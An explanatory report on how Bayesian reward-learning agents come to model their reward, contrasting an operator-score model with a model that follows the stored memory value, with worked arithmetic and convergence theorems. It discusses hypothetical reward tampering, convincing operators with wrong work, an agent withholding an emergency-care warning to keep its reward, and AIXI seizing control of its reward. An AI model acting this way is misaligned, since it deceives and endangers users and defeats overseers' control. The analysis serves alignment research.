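# Which World-Model a Reward-Learning Agent Converges To: The Intended Goal, the Recorded Reward, and What Data Can Decide

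## How a Bayesian agent learns what its reward depends on

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program, called an agent, can learn to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the people who run the agent try to make that number high only when it does what they want. The method has produced programs that beat people at chess and Go, but the problem is older than computers. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* traces it to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to a population of patients so as to cure the most. Each choice of treatment was an action and each cured patient a reward, and Thompson could learn how the treatments affected cures only from the patients as they came.

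An artificial agent receives its reward as a number, and a sufficiently general agent has to work out what that number depends on. Suppose a computer prints an answer to a question on a screen. A human operator reads the answer, decides how good it is, and types a score between 0 and 1. The computer stores the score in memory, and the learning program reads the stored number as its reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe a similar setup in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They include a human operator because nobody knows how to write a program that scores a good argument or a promising research agenda.

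The agent could come to treat any of several things in that room as its reward. To say which, and why, we need an exact account of how the agent forms its expectations.

### Actions, rewards and world-models

At each time step, the agent takes an action $a$ and then receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$ between 0 and 1. In the example, the action is the printed answer, the observation is the text the operator types in reply, and the reward is the score. The history, $h$, is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that takes the history and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action.

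To choose well, the agent has to predict what would follow from each thing it might do. A world-model, $\nu$, is one hypothesis about that. Given the history so far and a candidate action, it returns a probability for every possible pair of next observation and next reward. In symbols,

$$\nu : \mathcal{H}^* \times \mathcal{A} \leadsto \mathcal{O} \times \mathcal{R}$$

where $\mathcal{H}^*$ is the set of finite histories, $\mathcal{A}$, $\mathcal{O}$ and $\mathcal{R}$ are the sets of actions, observations and rewards, and the wavy arrow marks an output that may be random.

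This definition of a world-model is looser than the ones most reinforcement learning uses. Much of the field assumes that the next step depends only on the current state of the environment. A world-model here can use the entire history, so it can represent an operator who marks more harshly later in the afternoon, or one who remembers being fooled last week. It can be any program, and it may contain a detailed simulation of the room, the operator, the keyboard and the computer. Its output consists only of probabilities for observations and rewards, so the simulation is not visible in it.

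A world-model also predicts the reward. A programmer can write the scoring rule of chess into a chess program, leaving only the opponent's moves uncertain. The typed-score example has no such rule, so the agent has to learn to predict the score the same way it learns to predict the operator's next sentence. Each score it receives is therefore evidence about how the world works as well as something to maximize.

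Once a policy and a world-model are both fixed, so is the probability of any complete course of events. One multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the model's probability for each observation and reward that follows. The usual symbol for the result is $P^\pi_\nu$. From it comes the value of a policy, which is the total reward to expect from following it if the model is true:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h) = \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\left[\,\textstyle\sum r \mid h\,\right]$$

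Planning means finding the policy with the highest value. The designers choose how far ahead to sum rewards. Cohen and colleagues stop at the end of the current episode, a block with a fixed number of steps. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, sum over all future steps and shrink each reward by a constant factor for every step of delay.

### Prior, mixture and posterior

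The agent starts with a whole class $\mathcal{M}$ of world-models and does not know which of them is right. It gives each a positive weight $w(\nu)$, and the weights sum to 1. This is the prior. Averaging the models' probabilities with these weights produces the mixture, which has the symbol $\xi$:

$$P^\pi_\xi(h) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, P^\pi_\nu(h)$$

The mixture gives the probability of a history for someone who holds all the hypotheses at once, each with its own degree of belief. After the agent has seen history $h$, Bayes' rule gives the new weights, the posterior:

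$$w(\nu \mid h) = w(\nu)\,\frac{P^\pi_\nu(h)}{P^\pi_\xi(h)}$$

A model gains weight if it assigned the actual history a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one. The policy $\pi$ appears on the right but doesn't affect the result, because the probabilities of the agent's own actions appear in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so they cancel. A model's weight therefore changes only according to how well it predicted what the environment returned.

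Suppose the operator types only 0 or 1, and the agent has two models. Under the first, the operator likes short answers and gives a short one a 1 with probability 0.8. Under the second, length is irrelevant and a short answer gets a 1 with probability 0.4. The agent prints three short answers and receives three 1s. The probability of this is 0.8³, or 0.512, under the first model and 0.4³, or 0.064, under the second, a ratio of eight to one. If the two models began with equal weight, the first now has a weight of 0.89. If the first began with a weight of only 0.1, it now has 0.47, still slightly less than the second.

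The arithmetic is easier to see when Bayes' rule compares two models directly:

$$\frac{w(\nu_1 \mid h)}{w(\nu_2 \mid h)} = \frac{w(\nu_1)}{w(\nu_2)} \times \frac{P^\pi_{\nu_1}(h)}{P^\pi_{\nu_2}(h)}$$

Experience affects the models' weights only through the last fraction. If a model assigned probability zero to something that then happened, its weight falls to zero permanently. For this reason, *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, presents Bayesian learning as a generalization of Karl Popper's conjecture and refutation. The ratio between two models' weights stays at its starting value if both assigned the same probability to everything that happened.

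This works as intended only if the class $\mathcal{M}$ contains the true environment, $\mu$, the world-model that gives the correct probabilities for what the agent would receive under any course of action. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that Bayesian agents typically function well only under that condition. Since the true environment includes an operator and what the operator has read, the class has to be enormous. Cohen and colleagues suggest the set of all computable functions as one option, and concede that this makes their agent wildly impractical. They defend the exercise by analogy with minimax, the idealized way to search a game tree, which theorists understood before anyone could build a strong game-playing program on top of it.

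### Planning with all the models, or with one

A posterior spreads belief over many models, but an agent has to pick one action. There are two standard ways to choose that action from the posterior.

An agent can plan with the whole mixture just as it would with a single model, because a mixture of environment models is itself an environment model, as *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) proves. The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward in the mixture $\xi$. Its class contains every computable environment, and its prior is the one that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, under which a hypothesis loses weight exponentially with the length of the shortest program that computes it. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI gets the highest average reward over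 all these environments, weighted by the prior, but not the highest reward in each one. No computer can run AIXI exactly, though computable approximations exist. AIXI's performance also depends on its prior, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that some choices of universal prior keep it from ever coming to act optimally.

Alternatively, the agent can find the single model with the highest posterior weight, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model, and plan as though it were certainly true. Cohen et al.'s 2019 agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), does this at the start of every episode.

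When one model holds nearly all the weight, the two methods will usually pick the same action, but they can pick different ones while the agent is still unsure. Suppose that an answer in plain prose always earns 0.7, and the agent is unsure only about whether the operator likes equations. An answer with equations earns 1 under model A, which has weight 0.4, and 0 under model B, which has weight 0.6. The agent has ten answers left to give.

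The MAP planner adopts model B, under which equations earn nothing, so it writes prose ten times and collects 7. It learns nothing from this, because A and B predict the same reward for prose and the posterior never changes. The mixture planner averages over both models. If it tries equations once, then with probability 0.4 it earns 1 and can keep earning 1, for a total of 10. With probability 0.6 it earns 0 and returns to prose for the other nine answers, for a total of 6.3. The average is 7.78, which is more than 7, so it tries equations. With three or fewer answers left, the same calculation favours prose.

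The mixture planner explores without being programmed to, because its plan takes account of what it will know later. Genewein and colleagues make this point about AIXI, and add that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment, unlike agents whose designers give them a bonus for novelty. A MAP planner has no such reason to explore, because it takes one model as settled and so expects to learn nothing about which model is true. Cohen and colleagues therefore have a human mentor, a different person from the operator, choose all the actions in some episodes. The probability of such an episode rises with the amount of information the agent expects to gain from it.

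The choice of planner matters a good deal to what the agent takes its reward to be. In a mixture planner, every hypothesis about the reward influences the plan in proportion to its weight and to how much reward is at stake under it. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.1 can therefore decide the action if the stakes are high enough. A MAP planner uses only the most probable hypothesis, so one with a weight of 0.49 may have no influence, and a single further observation may then give it complete control.

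### The links between the answer and the number

Several physical steps connect the printed answer to the number that the learning program reads. The answer has some quality, the operator forms an opinion of that quality, someone presses keys, and a memory cell takes on a value. A world-model could use any of these to generate its predicted rewards, and each would make different actions worthwhile.

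| Link in the chain | Reward under a model that follows this link | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | How good the answer is | A better answer |
| Operator's opinion | The score that the operator thinks the answer deserves | A better answer, or one that merely convinces |
| Key press | The number that someone types | Any of the above, or control of the keyboard |
| Memory cell | The number in the cell | Any of the above, or a direct change to the cell |

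The literature discusses most of these possibilities. Cohen and colleagues concede that their agent has reason to produce convincing solutions, and that correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognize it. Cohen and Hutter imagine a Bayesian agent with two detailed models of the world, one in which reward equals whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard in Oxford, and one in which it equals how satisfied the operators are. The 2019 paper singles out two models further along the chain, an operator model in which reward is the score the operator gives, and a record model in which reward is the number stored in the computer, however it got there.

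The agent has to infer what its reward depends on, even though its designers know what they meant, because the learning program receives the reward as a number, such as 0.8 or 0.3, with no label. The operator could type a sentence explaining that the score stands for the quality of the work, but to the agent that sentence is one more observation. The record model can include an operator who types such sentences just as easily as the operator model can.

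The standard formalism does not help here either, because it was never meant to describe the hardware. By convention, the reward comes from the environment. The study notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* give the usual reason, which is that the computation of reward defines the agent's task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The formalism stipulates this, but in a real machine it depends on wiring and access, and it may be false. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a board-game program that could tamper with the sensor that counts its score. AIXI keeps the same separation between agent and environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" because they stand outside their environment and exchange only actions, observations and rewards with it. Yet the memory cell in the example is part of the environment, along with the operator and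 the keyboard, and a world-model rich enough to describe the room can also describe the cell.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, describe the same problem as telling a message from what it refers to. The designers send a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, and the agent must work out what that is. As long as the operator judges well and types what he means, and nothing disturbs the memory, all four links carry the same number at every step. The numbers would differ if the agent found a way to write to the memory cell. Under the operator model the agent gains nothing by doing this, but under the record model it could receive the maximum reward at every step from then on.

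## What it means for a model's reward to follow a feature of the world

So far, this report has described the operator model and the record model only informally, as models in which reward "is" a score or "is" a stored number. Cohen and colleagues needed a more precise definition in 2019 because they wanted to say that the rewards in certain world-models do not depend on events outside the operator's room. They noticed that this claim, taken literally, contains a type error. Events outside the room are physical, but a world-model's output is a probability, or a number that a program computes from a list of actions, so those events cannot cause it.

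Inspecting the program would not settle the matter either. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) point out in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that a world-model need not contain any representation of the world that a person would recognize, so it may have no variable that stands for the operator's score. They therefore treat the model as a black box, find something real whose behaviour matches the model's rewards, and ask what causes that real thing.

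### From a causal question to a matching test

The first of three definitions is that of a real-world feature, a function that takes the complete state of the real world at one moment and returns a number from 0 to 1. The function is partial, meaning that it may return nothing for some states. The score on the operator's keyboard is an example, since it has no value until someone types.

The agent receives one reward after each action, so a feature compared with rewards must also have one number per action. A feature is properly timed if, under every possible infinite sequence of actions, it has a value at some moment between each action and the next. Its value for step $t$, written $F_t$, is its value at the first such moment after action $t$.

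Meeting this condition requires defining the feature precisely. A memory cell always holds a value, but just after the agent prints an answer, that value is still the previous score. The feature must therefore be "the content of the cell when the learning program reads it", because the values of "the content of the cell" would lag one step behind the rewards. The operator's score is sometimes missing, because some answers would make the operator walk out without typing one. In the 2019 setup, the agent receives 0 for every remaining step of the episode once the door opens, so the feature must also have the value 0 in those cases.

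Finally, a world-model $\nu$ models a properly timed feature $F$ if its rewards have the same distribution as $F$ whatever the agent does. For every infinite sequence of actions $\alpha$, every step $t$ and every number $x$,

$$\Pr\left(F_t = x \mid \alpha_{\le t}\right) = \nu\left(r_t = x \mid \alpha_{\le t}\right)$$

where $\alpha_{\le t}$ is the sequence up to step $t$. The left side is a probability in the real world and the right side is a probability in the model. Nothing in the equation requires the model to represent $F$, or to compute its rewards in the way the world produces $F$.

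The definition matters because of what it implies for planning. If the agent commits to a sequence of actions, the total reward it expects in the model is the sum of the expected rewards at each step, and each of those equals the expected value of $F$ at that step in the world:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_\nu\left[r_t \mid \alpha\right] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[F_t \mid \alpha\right]$$

The sequence with the highest reward in the model therefore makes $F$ highest in the world. Cohen and colleagues state that maximizing reward within $\nu$ is identical to maximizing $F$ in reality. So we can say what an agent will in effect pursue without knowing how its model works inside.

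If the agent reacts to what it observes, the definition is slightly too weak to guarantee the identity. For example, an operator might toss a coin, type the result, and give a 1 if the agent's next answer names it correctly. Any fixed sequence of answers gets a 1 half the time, so a model that ignores the typed text and gives a 1 at random with probability one half satisfies the definition. An agent planning with that model would have no reason to read the text, though reading it would get a 1 every time. Requiring the model to match the feature and the observations jointly fixes this, and the argument seems to intend that requirement.

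### Which situations separate the four links

The previous section listed four links between the printed answer and the number the program reads. The memory cell and the key press are easy to turn into features. The operator's opinion is a fact about his mind, and therefore about the state of the world, although nobody can measure it directly. The 2019 phrase "the reward that the operator gives" covers both the opinion and the key press, as long as the operator types what he means.

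Quality is harder to treat as a feature of the world. The correctness of an answer to a sum is plainly a fact, but it is less clear that any function of the world's state returns the quality of a promising research agenda. The 2021 paper concedes that truth in human language "is not crisp", and in one variant of the agent it substitutes something measurable, calling an utterance enlightening if it helps people do better on prediction tasks. It may also take years to learn whether a research agenda was good, while a properly timed feature needs its value before the next action, so quality has to refer to the agenda as it appears on the screen.

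The table gives illustrative values for all four features in four situations.

| Situation | Quality | Operator's opinion | Key press | Memory cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work: a good answer, correctly marked and stored | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Persuasive but wrong work | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Typing error: the operator means 0.8 and types 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Altered memory cell: a poor answer, and a 1 overwrites its score | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

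If the program reads the cell, the agent receives the number in the last column every time. Honest work separates none of the features.

When work is persuasive but wrong, the operator's opinion and the later steps that produce the reward don't reflect its quality, so an agent whose reward follows his opinion has reason to convince him. Wei Dai gave an example in a comment on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), a forum post in which Michael Cohen invited public comment on the 2019 work before publication. An operator types in some symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. He does, but if the agent says yes, he will leave the room and the agent will get 0 for the rest of the episode. The agent maximizes the sum of the feature over the episode, so it answers no.

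A typing error makes the key press differ from the operator's opinion, but it need not change what the agent should do. Suppose the operator's finger slips one time in a hundred and enters a random score, 0.5 on average. The expected key press is then 0.99 times the operator's opinion plus 0.005. The answer with the highest expected opinion also has the highest expected key press, so the same answer is best under both models even though their predictions differ. The best action differs between the models only if the agent can affect the typing, for example by getting someone else to type. An altered memory cell does change the best action, but only under the record model.

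### Agreement on the actions the agent has tried

The definition of modelling a feature covers all sequences of actions, but the agent experiences only one. Suppose the agent has three possible actions at each step: print a good answer, print a poor answer, or run a command that overwrites the memory cell. Over ten steps there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences. In 1,024 of them the agent never runs the command, so the typed score and the content of the cell are the same number at every step. In the other 58,025 they can differ. An agent that has only printed answers for ten steps has experienced one of the 1,024 sequences, so its history fits both features.

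Two different features can therefore agree on all the evidence, and the models that follow them are still different models. Cohen makes this point on the forum about the operator model and the record model. As long as the agent's behaviour doesn't lead to tampering with the computer's memory, the two models make identical predictions about what will happen, and their predictions about other behaviour "don't get tested". He added that it took him months to notice that the record model was possible. A designer who lists the features the reward might follow can easily leave one out, and the data will not show the omission.

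The feature a model follows also depends on which actions are available. If no command on the computer could reach the cell, and no answer could persuade a person to alter it, the typed score and the cell's content would agree under every sequence of actions the agent could produce. A model of one would then also be a model of the other. Giving the agent a new action can split this single hypothesis into two without any change in the agent's experience.

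### What the definitions presuppose

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a lot. They set aside the metaphysical question of what the state of the world is, and assume only that the possible states form a well-defined set on which features can operate. They call making the timing condition mathematically precise an "enormous" project, but their argument only requires that it be possible in principle. They also assume that, in the real world, each outcome has a definite probability given any sequence of actions.

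The phrase "under all action sequences" treats the world as a function that takes in actions and returns results. *Embedded Agency* argues that a real environment is not such a function, because the agent is part of it. A program prints whatever its code and inputs make it print. To ask what the memory cell would have held if the program had printed something else, we need a rule for changing that one event while holding the rest of the world fixed, and the definitions don't supply one. Some actions might also destroy the computer. No further action would follow, so strictly speaking no feature has a value between each action and the next under every sequence. And a command that can overwrite the stored reward might overwrite the learning program too, whereas the 2019 safety theorem assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm. We can still use the definitions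 in the typed-score example, where it is clear enough what "if it had printed another answer" means, but they are weakest in the cases of tampering that they are meant to help describe.

A more practical difficulty is that the definition requires identical distributions, so a model that is off by one part in a thousand after a single sequence of actions does not model the feature at all. The 2019 paper's notion of approximate accuracy compares a model with the true environment along the agent's actual policy, so it does not measure how closely a model matches a feature.

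A looser definition allows a small error $\varepsilon$ at each step. Let the distance between two distributions be the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If the model's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the feature at every step and under every sequence of actions, then over $m$ steps their expected totals differ by at most $m\varepsilon$. The action sequence with the highest expected total reward in the model then has an expected feature total at most $2m\varepsilon$ below the best achievable. With ten steps and an error of 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.2 out of a possible total of 10.

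That bound depends on the match holding for every sequence. Suppose a model matches the operator's opinion to within 0.01 on every answer except one garbled string, for which it predicts a reward of 1 and the operator would give a 0. The average error across answers is small, but a planner searching for the action with the highest predicted reward will find the garbled string. High average accuracy therefore gives little assurance about what the agent will pursue, because the effect of a small average error depends on how it is distributed across actions.

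A model can follow more than one feature. The definition compares distributions, so if two features have the same distribution under every sequence of actions, a model that follows one also follows the other. For example, if a second operator would mark every answer with the same probabilities as the first, an operator model follows both operators' scores, even when the two would disagree. This is harmless for planning because any actions that raise the expected value of one score raise that of the other equally.

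Suppose an agent plans with a mixture of models that gives the operator model a weight of 0.9 and the record model a weight of 0.1. Its expected reward is then 0.9 times the typed score plus 0.1 times the content of the cell, which nobody would have chosen as a goal. A good answer that scores 0.8 has an expected reward of 0.8. If the agent also secretly overwrites the cell with a 1, the expected reward rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82, so the agent will do both unless overwriting the cell lowers its reward in some other way.

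At the other extreme, Cohen and colleagues allow that a world-model might not model "anything recognizable at all". The word "recognizable" matters because, read literally, the definitions let almost every model follow some contrived feature. If the agent's actions fix a model's rewards, for example, the model exactly follows "the number this model's program would compute from the computer's log of actions". That number is a function of the state of the world, because the log is part of that state. For a model with random rewards, the feature could also depend on some physical source of noise. This permissiveness also affects the paper's notion of a benign model, which requires only that a suitable feature exist. The definitions become informative once we restrict them to features we have some independent reason to care about, such as the four in the table.

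### Goals about the environment and goals about percepts

An older version of the distinction separates goals about the environment from goals about the agent's own sensory input, or percepts. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, introduces it with an agent that is supposed to put an apricot on a plate. The agent has a video camera pointed at the room, and a human observer presses a reward button whenever he sees an apricot on the plate. The article lists four ways the agent could get the reward without a real apricot on the plate. It could make fake apricots, take control of the button, change how the button affects the signal it receives, or take control of the signal directly. Fake apricots correspond to persuasive but wrong work, control of the button to control of the keyboard, and the last two ways to an altered memory cell.

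The article then turns the story into a toy problem, which nobody had tested when the article was written. Variables $E_1$ to $E_n$ describe the environment, and $E_1$ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. At each step the agent receives a complicated percept $S$, standing in for the camera image, and a simple reward $R$. Its action might be a list of numbers, which the designers clip to a narrow range, for example 0 to 0.5, during an initial training phase. Within that range the agent can affect only the variables up to some $E_m$. The others stay at zero, and while they do, $R$ equals $E_1$. Once the designers lift the restriction, the agent can also change the remaining variables, and some of their values produce reward with no apricot and with less effort. The article predicts that, under current training methods, the agent will learn to supply apricots in the first phase and switch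 to the easier interventions afterwards.

Under the 2019 definitions, $R$ and $E_1$ are two features that agree under every sequence of clipped actions but disagree under some unclipped sequences. A model of either feature would fit the first phase perfectly. The toy problem has the same structure as the typed-score example, and its designers decide when the actions that separate $R$ from $E_1$ become available.

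Arbital adds that a fair version of the test must let the agent's actions interfere with every percept, so that no feature at the sensors matches the apricot under all sequences. If some part of the camera image matched $E_1$ no matter what the agent did, an agent could learn to optimize that part of the image and appear to have solved the problem. In reality, a capable agent could break this match by putting a screen in front of the camera.

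Arbital contrasts the environment with the percept, whereas Cohen and colleagues treat the memory cell as part of the world, just like the apricot. For them, a goal about percepts is a goal about one more feature of the world, the one at the end of the chain. Their account deals better with features in the middle of the chain, such as the observer's opinion. An agent whose model's reward follows that opinion has a goal about the environment, because the observer is in the environment, but it would still serve him a fake apricot. Getting an agent to care about something beyond its sensors is therefore not enough if it cares about the wrong feature.

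Arbital's version explains why the agent has particular reason to model reward as following the last link in the chain. By definition, the true environment models the reward source, the physical quantity whose value arrives as reward. If the program reads a memory cell, that source is the content of the cell. The record model is then correct about reward under every sequence of actions, while the operator model is correct only while the cell holds what the operator typed. The designers want the agent to hold the operator model, even though it is wrong about the reward that tampering would produce.

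The article sketches two remedies. One is to use the statistics of causal models to identify $E_1$ as a hidden cause of the agent's percepts while the agent is still unable to interfere. The other is to train the agent against tampering. The designers repeatedly widen its range of actions, each time using an extra signal to mark the fake ways of getting reward, then switch the signal off and see whether the agent still avoids them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, comments in the article that this training is closer to something people could try, but that it might only teach the agent to avoid its own interference. He suggests a test in which somebody else starts interfering with the reward button. He hopes that an agent that had identified the apricot as the cause would go on supplying apricots. An agent that had learned only not to tamper with the button itself might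 follow a different feature, "reward that I did not tamper with", which coincides with the apricot whenever the agent is the only possible tamperer.

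## What more data can and cannot settle

An agent collects more evidence as it works, and under fairly weak conditions a Bayesian learner's predictions provably become as accurate as those of someone who knew the true environment from the start. This is of limited help in choosing between the operator model and the record model, because the two can make identical predictions for as long as the agent behaves well. When an accident makes their predictions differ, the evidence favours the record model.

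### How opinions merge

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins asked what happens when two people start with different beliefs about a process and then watch the same data indefinitely. *Merging of Opinions*, an online QuantEcon lecture for economists, explains that the answer depends on what each person rules out at the beginning. If every event with probability zero under one person's beliefs, $P$, also has probability zero under the other's, $Q$, then on data that $Q$ generates, their forecasts converge with probability 1. The forecasts come to agree about every event, including those that depend on the whole future, such as "the operator never again gives a 0".

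To apply this to a learning agent, let $Q$ be the true environment and $P$ the agent's mixture. If the true environment $\mu$ is in the agent's class with positive weight, then for any event $A$,

$$P^\pi_\xi(A) \ge w(\mu)\,P^\pi_\mu(A)$$

because $\mu$ is one of the terms in the average. Anything that can really happen therefore has a positive probability in the mixture, even if $w(\mu)$ is one in a billion, and the mixture's forecasts merge with the truth. The argument doesn't require the operator's habits to be stable, or one step to be independent of the next.

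It does require a positive weight on the truth itself. QuantEcon simulates two people who estimate the bias of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One begins by expecting heads 11% of the time and the other 89%, and each spreads belief smoothly over all possible biases. Their forecasts for the next flip both approach 0.65. But both give zero probability to the bias being exactly 0.65, so after any number of flips they still give zero probability to the long-run share of heads being exactly 0.65, an event whose true probability is 1. Their beliefs about the whole future therefore stay as far from the truth as possible.

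The two people do eventually agree with each other, although QuantEcon needs a different theorem to show this for this coin. After 600 flips, the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is still 0.23, down from 0.99.

### Predicting with the single most probable model

The 1962 theorem covers an agent that predicts with the whole mixture. BoMAI, the 2019 agent, plans with the MAP model alone, so it needs a separate result, which Hutter (2009) gives in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*. Minimum description length (MDL) picks the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. This is the MAP model if describing a model takes $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, where $w$ is its prior weight. Hutter proves that if the class is countable and contains the true environment, the MAP model's forecasts of the whole future merge with the truth with probability 1.

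The case without randomness shows why this works. Suppose the agent ranks the models from most to least probable and always predicts with the first one that the data have not refuted. Each wrong prediction refutes the model that made it, so if the true model is number $m$ on the list, the agent makes at most $m-1$ errors. An agent that instead takes a weighted vote of the surviving models does much better, because each error removes at least half of the surviving weight. If the weights fall off as $1/i^2$ and the true model is number 1,000, the first method can make 999 errors, while the second makes at most about 20.

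A similar gap remains when the models are random. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) proves error bounds for MDL that are exponentially worse than those for the full mixture, and shows that the bounds are sharp even when every model is a coin with a fixed bias. An agent that plans with a single model can therefore learn more slowly than one that plans with the full mixture.

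Neither method limits how long the agent may take to predict the whole future correctly. Suppose the operator gives 1s forever in one model, but in the true model he gives 1s for $n$ steps and 0s from then on. The agent can't tell the two models apart until those $n$ steps have passed, and $n$ can be any number.

Hutter proves the general case by tracking the ratio of the data's probability under a model to its probability under the true distribution. With probability 1, this ratio approaches a limit. If the limit is zero, the model eventually scores worse than the true distribution and the agent stops selecting it. If the limit is positive, the model's forecasts merge with the true probabilities on that sequence of data. So the models that remain eligible are good predictors. For infinite classes, the proof must also show that the agent is unlikely to keep returning to models far down the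 list.

This proof does not show that the method finds the true model. Hutter gives the example of a coin with a fixed bias and a rival model whose bias swings around that value by smaller and smaller amounts. If the swings shrink at a suitable rate, the ratio between the two models can keep crossing the threshold at which the method switches, so the method never settles on either. He accepts this and measures only predictive success. That is reasonable for a weather forecaster, since two models that agree about tomorrow's weather are equally useful. An agent that uses its models to choose actions also needs them to be right about actions it has not taken.

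### Why the truth keeps its weight

These results would be of little use if unlucky data could drive the true environment's weight to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the weight stays above some positive constant. Their lemma covers the true environment and the human mentor's true policy together, but the same argument works for the environment alone.

The trick is to follow the inverse of the truth's weight, $1/w(\mu \mid h)$, which would grow without limit if the weight approached zero. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ and receives $e$, an observation and a reward. By Bayes' rule, the inverse weight gets multiplied by $\xi(e \mid ha)/\mu(e \mid ha)$, the mixture's probability for $e$ divided by the true one. Averaging over what could really happen gives

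$$\sum_e \mu(e \mid ha)\,\frac{1}{w(\mu \mid h)}\,\frac{\xi(e \mid ha)}{\mu(e \mid ha)} = \frac{1}{w(\mu \mid h)}\sum_e \xi(e \mid ha) \le \frac{1}{w(\mu \mid h)}$$

where the sum runs over outcomes that are truly possible. The true probabilities cancel, and the mixture's probabilities add up to at most 1. So the expected inverse weight at the next step is never higher than the present one.

For example, suppose the operator gives short answers a 1 with probability 0.8, the rival model puts that probability at 0.4, and the true model and the rival start with equal weight. The inverse of the true model's weight is then 2. If the next score is a 1, the true model's weight rises to 2/3 and the inverse falls to 1.5. If the score is a 0, the weight drops to 1/4 and the inverse rises to 4. The average inverse after the next score is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, the same as before.

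A quantity that is never negative, and whose expected next value never exceeds its present value, has probability zero of growing to infinity. By a standard inequality, the chance that the true environment's weight ever falls to $1/k$ of its starting value is at most $1/k$. If that weight starts at 0.1, there is at most a 1% chance that it ever drops to 0.001.

Even if the weight on a world-model stays above zero, it may stay well below 1, because a rival model that fits the agent's experience equally well also keeps some weight.

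### Accuracy along the agent's own path

These theorems all describe the sequence of events that occurs as the agent acts. Hutter applies his result to reinforcement learning by holding the policy fixed, and concludes that the MAP model's estimate of that policy's value approaches the true value. He warns that this conclusion is weaker than it may appear, because an agent that always follows the policy with the highest estimated value often explores too little to find a better one.

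Cohen and colleagues get somewhat further with their mentor episodes, whose probability is proportional to what the agent expects to learn from them. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and the probability of mentor episodes shrinks to zero. This can happen only if the agent has become accurate about what follows from the mentor's actions. BoMAI's MAP model therefore becomes accurate about the results of both the agent's actions and the mentor's. Since the agent chooses the plan its model rates highest, it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, to within an arbitrarily small margin.

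If the mentor never runs the command that overwrites the memory cell, the agent learns nothing from the mentor about what reward would follow. The agent can be right about every answer that it prints or the mentor would print, and still be wrong about that command. The agent also can't work out how accurate it has become because, as Cohen and colleagues note, it doesn't know the factor that links its expected information gain to its prediction error.

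### Nine to one, and then a fault

Suppose the agent gives the operator model nine times the weight of the record model. The operator scores an answer 0.8, the cell holds 0.8, and the agent receives a reward of 0.8. Both models gave this outcome the same probability, so the odds remain 9 to 1. A million more such scores would not change them. The agent may learn a great deal about the operator's tastes from these scores, which changes the weights of many other models, but the odds between two models that differ only in whether reward follows the score or the cell will stay the same.

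Then a hardware fault occurs. The operator gives a 0, the cell holds a 1, and the agent, which can see both numbers, receives a reward of 1. Under the operator model, a reward of 1 after a score of 0 has a probability of one in a million. Under the record model, the reward is whatever the cell holds, so a 1 was certain. The new odds are

$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{0.000001}{1} = \frac{9}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

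or about 111,000 to 1 in favour of the record model. A million matching scores had done nothing for the operator model, and one mismatch has all but eliminated it.

The agent made no mistake and Bayes' rule did not fail, because the record model is the one that correctly describes where the reward comes from.

The same thing can happen at each link between the answer and the number. If the operator means to type 0.8 but types 0.3, and later mentions the slip, this is evidence against the model that follows his opinion and for the models that follow the key press or the cell. If he praises an answer that the agent later learns was wrong, this is evidence against the model that follows quality. The agent learns from the stored numbers as its rewards, so each visible discrepancy favours whichever feature is nearer to the reward source. No comparison of a score, a cell and a reward can favour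 the feature farther from the source, because the reward always matches the cell.

Cohen and colleagues (2021) consider the hypothesis that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Since this hypothesis is true, they argue, it will likely come to dominate AIXI's beliefs, and AIXI would then take over the provision of its own reward if it could. The convergence theorems alone don't show that the true hypothesis will dominate, because a false hypothesis that agrees with it about everything the agent experiences loses no weight. The two hypotheses must disagree about some event, and the agent must observe that event. Both conditions seem easy to meet over a long enough working life, since people mistype and memory chips fail, but how soon they are met depends on the machine and on what the agent can observe.

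### What the agent has to see

In the example, the agent saw the score and the contents of the cell. With less information, the same fault can leave its beliefs almost unchanged. The table compares three cases, each starting from odds of 9 to 1 for the operator model. It assumes that the agent is sure of whatever it sees, and that the two models assign the same probability to everything except the reward.

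| What the agent sees when the fault occurs | Probability of the reward under the operator model | Probability of the reward under the record model | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
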